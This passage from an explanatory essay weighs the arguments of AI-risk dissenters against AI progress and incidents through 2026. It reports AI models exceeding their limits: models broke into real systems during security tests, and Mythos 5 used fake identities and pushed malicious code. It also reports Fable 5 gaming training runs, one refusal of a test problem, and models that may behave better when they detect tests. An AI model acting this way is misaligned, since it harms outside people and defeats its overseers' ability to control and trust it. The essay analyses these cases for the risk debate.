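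Her own research makes the word "tool" harder to rely on. In the same interview she cited a zoologist's theory that the evolution of sight set off an arms race among animals, which could now hunt, hide and find their way. She concluded that the purpose of perception is action. She wants AI to understand three-dimensional space so that robots, for example, can act in it, and one type of model she described to Bloomberg plans a robot's next step. Either a robot that chooses its own actions is still a tool, in which case a tool can also be an agent in Russell's sense, or it isn't, and her argument does not apply to the machines she is working towards.

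### Public money and the ibuprofen test

Li's main remedy is public investment. She campaigned for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics and non-profits computing power, data and training. She told Scientific American in June 2026 that computing power, data and talent were rapidly concentrating in private companies, while federal spending on science had not risen for many years.

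Li explained part of the reasoning to Frueh using ibuprofen as an example. Most people, including Li, don't know exactly how it works, but they trust it because public and private researchers have studied and tested it. She wanted the public sector to do the same for AI. HAI was already comparing language models, but it lacked the resources to do it as well as she wanted.

People who fear extinction should like this proposal too, since they also need tests by someone other than the seller. But public computing power would not go only to testing models for dangerous flaws. A professor could also use it to make a model more capable, which might bring Russell's problem closer.

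Treating AI like ibuprofen would also take more than research funding, because regulators can keep a drug off the market if its maker has not shown that it is safe. An academic laboratory that found a dangerous AI model could only publish the result and hope that the company listened. Li told Frueh that policy should not mean regulation alone, but she wanted policies to deal with harms in fields such as health care and finance. Somebody would also need the power to stop a release if the danger could spread beyond any one field.

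### Disagreement inside the institute

HAI has no single position on extinction. *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2021), an early event listed as Stanford HAI's, is only weak evidence of disagreement because the debate belonged to another organisation, the DLI. DLI members made up both teams, and Etchemendy moderated. The questions included whether robots would take over the planet and whether worrying about intelligent machines was "a red herring". HAI filed the event under automation and labour.

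The September 2026 panel is better evidence, because all three speakers were Stanford scholars with positions at HAI. Diyi Yang, a computer scientist, said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to satisfy an objective, as the vacuum cleaner did, but she was struck by the scale of the cooperation in the Hugging Face break-in. Surya Ganguli, a physicist who helped found HAI, warned that groups of interacting models could develop "whole new emergent properties" and that the science of such groups was only beginning.

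Rob Reich, a political scientist and one of HAI's associate directors, was more worried by what looked like deliberate deception. Since nobody has a mature science that explains how these models behave, he said, "I think we have genuine cause for concern." Reich was treating loss of control as a present problem, which is hard to reconcile with Li's remark about science fiction, though he was not predicting extinction. Pinney (2026) reported in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group* that in October he joined a group advising California's governor on the state's AI safety framework.

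It is less clear whether Christopher Manning, who co-founded HAI and works on machine learning and language, rejects the existential-risk view. In 2025 he wrote an essay with Li, Landay and Etchemendy that urged universities to reclaim AI research for the public good, a goal people can support whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

On 9 November 2026, HAI sponsored a talk by Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September had set off the new wave of warnings. Grayson (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*, reported that about 200 people attended Coxon's conversation with Reich. Coxon wanted governments to limit training to 5% of AI computation and to monitor chips to enforce the limit. When he called political activism "cringe", Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve everything. Coxon said ideally he would.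 HAI evidently thought his warning deserved a hearing, though sponsoring the talk did not mean agreeing with him.

Coxon's plan resembles an example Li had given in August. She observed that nuclear physicists publish most of their research while governments tightly control uranium, and argued that AI likewise need not be completely open or completely closed. She was not proposing a cap on training, but if advanced AI depends on scarce chips, governments may be able to control it in a way she and Etchemendy thought impossible in 2018.

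Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, asked from the audience whether companies could measure, before releasing a model, the mass unemployment it would cause. Coxon replied that this was hard and recommended releasing models gradually so that society had time to adjust.

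## Whether AI progress to 2026 counts against the dissenters

AI has improved much faster than Ng and Jordan expected. That counts against them as forecasters, but it doesn't settle whether AI threatens humanity. Some of what Gopnik and Li have said wasn't a prediction, so no amount of progress could refute it.

### Forecasts and definitions

| Claim | Kind of claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
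| Ng, 2015: evil AI is perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away | Forecast, with an admission that he did not know | Still open, but his reasons for it have failed |
| Jordan, 2019: for the foreseeable future, computers will not match people at abstract reasoning about real situations | Forecast with no end date | Wrong about mathematics, partly right about open-ended work |
| Li, 2023: "as of now", social risks are more urgent than extinction | Ranking that depends on the date | Needs a fresh defence after the break-ins of 2026 |
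| Gopnik and co-authors, 2025: large models are not "primarily" agents | Mostly a definition | No result can refute it |
| Gopnik and co-authors, 2025: existing systems are very far from people's ability to find out the truth | Description of the systems of the time | Out of date for well-defined problems |

Ng's figure referred to evil AI, so he can still say that nobody has built any. His reasons for it, a shortage of labelled examples and a missing algorithm, have held up badly. Developers got round the shortage by training models first on unlabelled text and then through trial and error. Eleven years after Ng's interview, Mollick (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used AGI to mean AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. That definition excludes physical work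 and most of what a job involves. He also found the model's abilities uneven.

Jordan wrote in his 2019 essay that high-level reasoning remained elusive, which was a fair description of AI at the time. His forecast that computers would stay behind people for the foreseeable future is harder to judge because it has no date, but few readers in 2019 would have taken that phrase to mean less than seven years.

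Gopnik's claim that large models are not primarily agents is very hard to refute. If a company connected a model to tools and left it working for a week, she could still say that the model was a cultural technology and the agent was something the company had built around it. But for the same reason, her claim can't reassure anyone about the company's product.

Russell's 2022 forecasts were no better, so anyone who trusts Ng and Jordan less for underestimating large models should trust him less too.

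### Programs, proofs and experiments

Software provides some of the clearest evidence that AI can now carry out long tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. The testers then ran the programs on problems the agents had not seen. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, beat the expert solution on 86 of 100 tasks.

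AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had already helped to solve long-standing problems when it scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematical questions. A proof requires correct reasoning at every step, and nobody can copy the proof of an open problem from existing texts, so these results contradict the view that reasoning would stay beyond computers. They are weaker evidence against Jordan's narrower point about real situations, because proving a theorem doesn't require knowing the circumstances of a particular case, such as that a hospital has replaced its scanner.

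Experiments are closer to what he had in mind. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently a model chooses experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research problems and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model decided which experiment to run next, and a separate coding agent ran it and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single powerful chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had the same limits and coding agent, and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

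A model that takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which would cut the expert's 40 hours to about 17. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably better than the experts, but how much better is uncertain. GPT-4, from 2023, averaged 0.03. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changes its score.

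The multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of their final results has improved more steadily, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models' speed at reaching a good answer has therefore improved much faster than their ability to find an excellent one.

These problems suited the models because each came with a quick and reliable score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known how the scoring worked.

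Paid freelance work is even messier. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real projects in fields such as architecture and animation. Human judges compare an agent's work with that of a paid professional. The Decoder reported that the best agent did at least as well as the professional on 2.5% of the 240 projects when the index began, and on 16.1% eight months later. The rate rose about sixfold, but the best agent still fell short on about five projects in six. Jordan was wrong that computers would remain poor at reasoning, but he can still argue that they lag behind people when the situation is untidy and nobody has defined success for them.

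### Reused ideas and first attempts

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its staff. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

In a test from the previous month, GPT-6 Astra misinterpreted its own results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then treated these failures as an important discovery about the models.

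Gopnik would expect results like these, since she thinks large models pass on what people already know and are much worse at discovering anything new. Two larger studies seem to support her. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a better way of training a language model. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After allowing for the extra time its method took, Sol achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

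Maier (2026) summarises the other study in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. In it, 936 agents wrote research papers for 12 weeks. On the most popular topic, 20% of the agents' papers introduced something new, such as a method or a test, compared with 90% of papers by people on the same topic.

### Is this Gopnik's gap?

The human papers had already passed review at leading conferences and the agents' papers had not, so the comparison counts less against the agents than it seems to. In another part of the study, AI judges, blind to authorship, compared 202 agent papers with ordinary papers by people. They rated the human papers only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agents' papers about two points higher for rigour. AI judges may undervalue originality, but the novelty gap would have to be many times larger to match the contrast between 20% and 90%.

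Owen and Bye also compared the models with a technique that had succeeded, though most ideas that researchers try fail. Their follow-up tests fit Gopnik's distinction badly. Newer models that had apparently memorised the paper still failed to match it, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. So besides lacking the idea, the models were bad at putting a published method into practice, which is closer to transmission than to innovation.

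Jaffe and Sherburn provide the best evidence on this question because they judged people and AI by the same standard. They had a model sort 540 solutions from their test by novelty, and none contained a part that wasn't already in the literature. The same was true of every solution the human experts submitted, so this result doesn't show that AI is more like a library than the experts were. Of the experts' solutions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published parts, and 8% changed one of the parts.

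The software that runs the agents may also be part of the reason they stick to a first idea. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that research agents tend to get stuck in one small region of possible solutions. His remedy is to make several copies of an agent at intervals, give each the accumulated files but a blank conversation, and continue with whichever copy does best. Over 13 long tasks, this raised the average score by 66% compared with a single uninterrupted run using the same amount of computation. Similarly, the adults in Gopnik's blicket experiments were slow to consider an "and" rule because of their experience.

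Her distinction also leaves out a lot of useful work in between. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. In 496 cases it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, and in 923 it extended the analysis. Most of these extensions were probably modest, but they were not in the original articles.

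Gopnik's position is stronger on choosing what to study, which TasteVal did not test because Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems. In a separate Anthropic test, Fable 5 picked the better of two proposals for AI safety research. It agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own questions and wrote papers on them after people gave them a sentence or two about the area. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a small workshop, but rated their novelty low.

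Gopnik's contrast between transmission and innovation therefore describes a real weakness, but it is one of degree and may be short-lived. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends dating every limitation and treating it as evidence only about the model tested. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them, much as children did with the blicket machine. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels. In early 2025, Gopnik and her co-authors could reasonably say that AI was very far from finding things out for itself, but they would need much narrower wording now.

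### A theorem and an off switch

A machine that proves a theorem refutes the claim that machines cannot reason, but not the claim that people will be able to keep machines under control. We would expect such proofs equally whether or not advanced AI will stay obedient, so they aren't evidence for either outcome.

Progress in 2026 makes it much easier to believe that somebody will build the capable, goal-pursuing system in Russell's argument. But test scores in mathematics or programming are not evidence of whether the system's designers will get its goal wrong or fail to make it accept correction.

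Greater ability does make a loss of control more harmful. Ng puts the chance that a rogue system would gain the power to kill everyone at 1%. If better systems raised that chance to 10%, his estimate of the risk of extinction would rise tenfold, but only to one in a million. He could therefore accept everything that AI has achieved since 2023 and still call the danger vanishingly small. To change his mind about the rest of the calculation, he would need evidence of how AI systems behave when nobody is stopping them.

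### Two explanations of the 2026 break-ins

Some evidence of that kind arrived in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had given them a real connection. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

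A few weeks later, when Cerf asked about the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Jordan explained it as bad engineering practice. Chemical engineers, he said, would never let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get. In his view, OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments" that encouraged the agents to act freely, and alarmists then portrayed the result as machines plotting to destroy humanity.

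His diagnosis fits Anthropic's cases well, although he was not talking about them. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards against hacking, which is normal in such tests and makes a secure environment essential. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions set no limits on where the models could look for their target. The company also missed one of the incidents when it first searched its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that the environment was already open, so no model had decided to break out of a closed one.

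Poor engineering explains how the models reached the internet, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. Anthropic accepted blame for both the access and the behavior in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It admitted a failure of operational security, and also found that its models engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

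The models also seem to have stuck to the tasks people gave them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). This could reassure Gopnik somewhat, but not Russell, whose coffee-fetching machine is dangerous because it sticks to its task. One of Anthropic's models stopped after identifying the system it had entered as unrelated to the exercise, so not every model behaved recklessly.

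Jordan's explanation and Anthropic's lead to different predictions. If the problem is careless testing, sealing the environment and giving clear instructions should stop the incidents, whichever model is involved. If the models are part of the problem, some should overstep far more often than others in the same environment, and some overstepping should continue after the instructions improve.

In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the model was severely dishonest and created fake identities. Anthropic's finding of no concealment in the other four cases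 therefore doesn't apply to its models in general.

A faulty connection cannot explain this case. Jordan could reply that it is bad practice to give a model open internet access with its safeguards off, and the institute no longer does so by default. But the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This suggests that the behavior depends on the model as well as the quality of the test.

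The two organisations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Developers may have trained them better, in which case Jordan can fairly say that this was an engineering problem and that good engineering solved it. Or newer models may be better at detecting when they are being tested, in which case the improvement might disappear outside the laboratory and engineers would have lost one of their main ways of checking their work.

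A good experiment would run several models many times in a sealed imitation of the internet, with clear limits in half the runs and vague ones in the rest. Jordan should expect every model to overstep almost never when the limits are clear. Russell should expect some models to keep overstepping even then, especially if they mistake the imitation for the real internet. OpenAI has already designed an evaluation based on the Hugging Face break-in, so experiments like this are practical.

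### What would change each dissenter's mind

Ng allowed for other AI systems failing to report or stop a rogue one 1% of the time. He should revise his view if they fail much more often. The records of the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, offer a first check. If hardly any of the agents tried to report or stop the others, his figure looks much too low. He could object that copies from one company are bad at policing each other and that he was counting on other companies' systems. Researchers could test that by having models from different companies work together and making one of them misbehave.

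Jordan should reconsider his view if AI systems repeatedly overstep their limits in tests that a chemical or aviation engineer would consider sound, because he could no longer blame bad practice. More theorems proved by AI should not change his view. His doubts about superintelligence rest on a different claim, that no single system can replace what many people know locally. He would have to reconsider those doubts if one model could keep a city's restaurants supplied better than the farmers, drivers and cooks in his Martian story do, without relying on their knowledge.

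The strongest evidence against Gopnik's view would be a model that chose a goal nobody had given it and invented a concept to pursue it, because that would meet her definition of an agent. Her comparison of AI to a library would stop being reassuring about danger even if a less impressive system kept working on a task after its user had withdrawn it and got round attempts to stop it.

Li ranks risks by urgency, so her position should depend on how much harm loss of control is causing and how likely it is to get worse. She would presumably change her priorities if an incident hurt as many people as disinformation or job loss. But waiting for such an incident would be a mistake if the first serious one might be irreversible. Aviation regulators investigate near misses for this reason, and the scholars on the September panel at Li's own institute were already treating the Hugging Face break-in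 as a near miss.

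## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms or serve AI companies

Li and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Ng and Jordan argue that AI companies spread fear to get publicity and to shape the rules they will have to follow. Either charge could be correct even if the danger is real, since a true warning can take attention from other problems or make someone money.

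### What five frightening headlines do to a reader

The charge that extinction warnings distract from present harms spread quickly after the extinction statement of May 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial from that June urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, conducted between February and June 2024. The first and third took place in the United States, and the second was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Another read about immediate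 harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction stories distract people, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did.

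| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000) | Experiment 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. Only the +0.18 effect clearly remained significant, and it is the opposite of what the distraction charge predicts, because reading about extinction made people think AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. The −0.42 effect fits the charge, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment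 (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

Participants in the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would be far worse than biased software. They may not have been using the same scale for both.

Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

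Later tests have examined a related question, which is what messages move people. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that worked with all of them began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face break-in and only then catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to measure public opinion, but it's hard to see how extinction warnings compete with present harms if campaigners need to raise those harms to get people to listen to the warnings.

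### Hearings, newsrooms and grants

Li was mostly concerned with distraction in institutions, which an experiment on readers cannot test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals but leave open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

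The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues most forcefully that extinction warnings have shaped policy in AI companies' favor. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, points out that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed documented harms and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. Within months she was pressing to weaken the EU's AI Act.

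This establishes the order of events but not the cause. In 2023 lobbyists had plenty of other arguments against the Act, including that European companies needed protection from foreign competitors. The final law still covers present harms. Constantin notes that one paragraph lists disinformation and cyberattacks alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. Kayser-Bril could still be right about enforcement, because listing these risks together doesn't determine how much effort regulators will put into each.

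His evidence also doesn't separate the share of attention that present harms receive from the amount. Suppose a committee holds four hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and after the extinction warnings it holds ten, half of them about extinction. The share about present harms falls from 100% to 50%, but the number rises from four to five. To find out whether extinction is a distraction, researchers would need to know what the committee would otherwise have discussed, which might have been something unrelated to AI.

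Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language news articles on the harms of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal harms such as job loss and political deception appeared in 50.6% of them, legal and rights issues in 32.9%, and existential risks in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles. Even if all of those had been about other harms instead, coverage of other harms would have been only about 8% greater. Extinction could still have dominated the front pages for a few weeks in 2023, and the sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls. But the figures are difficult to reconcile with the idea that extinction drove everything else out of the news.

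There is less evidence on whether the warnings drew money away from work on present harms. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations plan such grants months ahead, so these may reflect decisions made before the warnings. The grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the warnings.

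In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for AI development to slow down. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was then growing. If the executives meant to draw attention away from that opposition, they failed. Six weeks later Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that the industry's political groups were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

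### How a safety rule could help the companies it binds

Ng told a Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were hyping fear to create rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg that they were doing it again, Constantin reported. He was describing regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to suit themselves and keep out competitors.

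Regulation can protect large AI companies because fixed costs weigh more heavily on small ones. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $5 million a year on tests, paperwork and lawyers. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 25% for a start-up that takes in $20 million, which could close it. The large company loses a little money and faces less competition. The R Street Institute calls this "raising their rivals' costs", and describes how sincere campaigners help by persuading lawmakers that the danger is the main thing to regulate. Economists call the campaigners in such alliances "Baptists", after the churchgoers who wanted bars closed on Sundays, as did the bootleggers who sold liquor on those days.

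Open-weight developers, who publish a model's parameters so that anyone can run and modify it, would suffer more. They give the model away, so they would have no revenue from selling it to pay for the tests. They also can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a rule that required them to be able to shut it down, or made them liable for what strangers did with it, might amount to a ban.

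Jordan sees why the leading companies might welcome that. He told Cerf that most businesses would rather run AI themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic. Chinese open-weight models now let them do so, he said, and this could threaten the two companies' existence. He called their appeals for regulation "theater" and said they would like total control over how governments regulate them.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is especially likely where technology changes fast, regulators know less than the industry, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI, which makes the charge plausible but isn't evidence that anyone acted on such a motive.

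### What the companies lobbied for

If Ng is right, we would expect the companies that warn of extinction to campaign for expensive rules that also bind their smaller rivals. His best evidence is that Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, since licensing is a classic barrier to entry.

The following year, California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have had no direct obligations under it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, although OpenAI's Altman had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it lukewarm support. These positions were nearly the opposite of what the ladder theory predicts, but start-ups that modified large open-weight models still worried about losing access to them.

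In Brussels, too, companies mostly fought for weaker rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024 for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts described attempts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power that triggered its stricter duties. A wide open-source exemption makes it easier for new companies to enter the market. Two of the experts mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it.

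Most of the 17 experts feared that the industry would win weak rules or none at all, and only three mentioned that companies might use rules against competitors. One of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. A $5 million compliance bill would add 0.5% to that. The sample was small and excluded anyone working for a company that develops such models, but the experts' view is consistent with the observation in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulatory protection from competitors in recent decades.

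The sums in Washington have become much larger. AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors had different goals. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reported that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were spending to block state AI rules and to punish the lawmakers who proposed them. Bond and McDaniel's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) described an industry divided over regulation.

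Companies that don't talk about extinction also lobby. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Companies could still capture regulators by supplying most of what they read. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. However, public comments are only the visible channel, and a company that wanted a favour would be more likely to ask for it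 privately.

Ng's charge fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. One of Wei and colleagues' experts, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want governments to turn their existing practices into law, so that they face no extra costs while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic published its own safety policy in 2023, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a milder California law that requires large developers to publish one. The law's heaviest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so it does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups, though it could burden a large rival that had done less.

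### Fear as publicity

The other half of the charge is that frightening people attracts investors, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of such talk has made the leading AI companies richer, with venture capitalists investing billions more each time. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of those companies, still thinks many of their staff sincerely believe the warnings.

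*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which investment led to the alarm rather than the reverse. ChatGPT drew interest and money into generative AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Lennard acknowledged that AI shares had fallen during the warnings of September 2026. This is weak evidence against the idea that such warnings are successful advertising, since it covers only a few days of share prices.

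Jordan thinks extinction warnings could be useful to OpenAI and Anthropic after the share sales they are preparing. He told Cerf that a listed company has to explain every three months why it missed its targets, and that "we're saving humanity" would be a ready-made excuse. This is a guess, and investors might not accept the excuse. But both companies are valued at close to $1 trillion, so even a small effect on the share price would be worth billions of dollars to their owners.

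Neither theory explains why people outside the companies give the same warnings. Russell drafted his open letter in January 2015, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Hinton gave up his job at Google so he could speak. Jordan himself makes an exception for Bengio.

Jordan is harsher about young employees who resign in public. He told Cerf that they claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options, and that resigning makes them feel virtuous and important. Vanity may explain some of the drama, but holding stock options is a financial reason not to call for limits on AI. If Jacob Coxon still owns part of Anthropic, his proposal to limit training to 5% of AI computation would probably make him poorer.

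### The same test for everyone

Ng has a lot to lose from fear of AI and from expensive rules. He runs AI Fund, which builds and invests in AI start-ups, and he sells AI courses through DeepLearning.AI and Coursera, which he co-founded. Rules that made open-weight models scarce would raise his start-ups' costs, and students who expect AI to cause a catastrophe may not pay to study it. In 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so he has a duty to a company that profits from one of the firms he criticises.

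**Li's** commercial interests in AI have grown quickly. AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 16 November 2026, and she became AMD's executive vice president and chief scientist, according to Gioino (2026), in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. AMD paid in its own shares, and a training cap like Coxon's would hurt the company because it sells AI chips. Li and Etchemendy set out her priorities in 2018, long before this deal, but her sharpest dismissal of extinction risk dates from 2024, the year she co-founded World Labs.

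Li has also failed to disclose a company tie. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that she had omitted World Labs when signing an article calling for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy, and that four of the other 16 signatories had also left out ties to companies. A later note said that several signatories had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. Kayser-Bril also draws on tobacco, but accuses AI companies of exaggerating future dangers, whereas cigarette makers cast doubt on present ones.

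Jordan and Gopnik have no business interest as obvious as these, but their research programmes would gain money and students if more people accepted their views of AI. The same is true of almost every professor who takes a position.

Safety researchers also have a financial interest in the danger being taken seriously. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more. A researcher whose salary comes from that money would find it awkward to conclude that the risk is negligible. Russell's centre began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Hadfield-Menell, who helped to expose Li's omission, was one of Russell's co-authors on the off-switch paper. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that the movement now spends money on elections too.

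Companies that allege regulatory capture may have the clearest motive themselves. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these accusations are sincere, and their examples include Andreessen Horowitz, whose investments would benefit from lighter rules.

### What a motive can tell a reader

A person's motive affects how much we should learn from what they say. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears a warning from a disinterested expert who would give one 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Out of 100 such cases, the expert would warn in eight of the ten dangerous ones and 18 of the 90 safe ones. Eight of those 26 warnings would be correct, so the reader should now put the chance of danger at about 31%.

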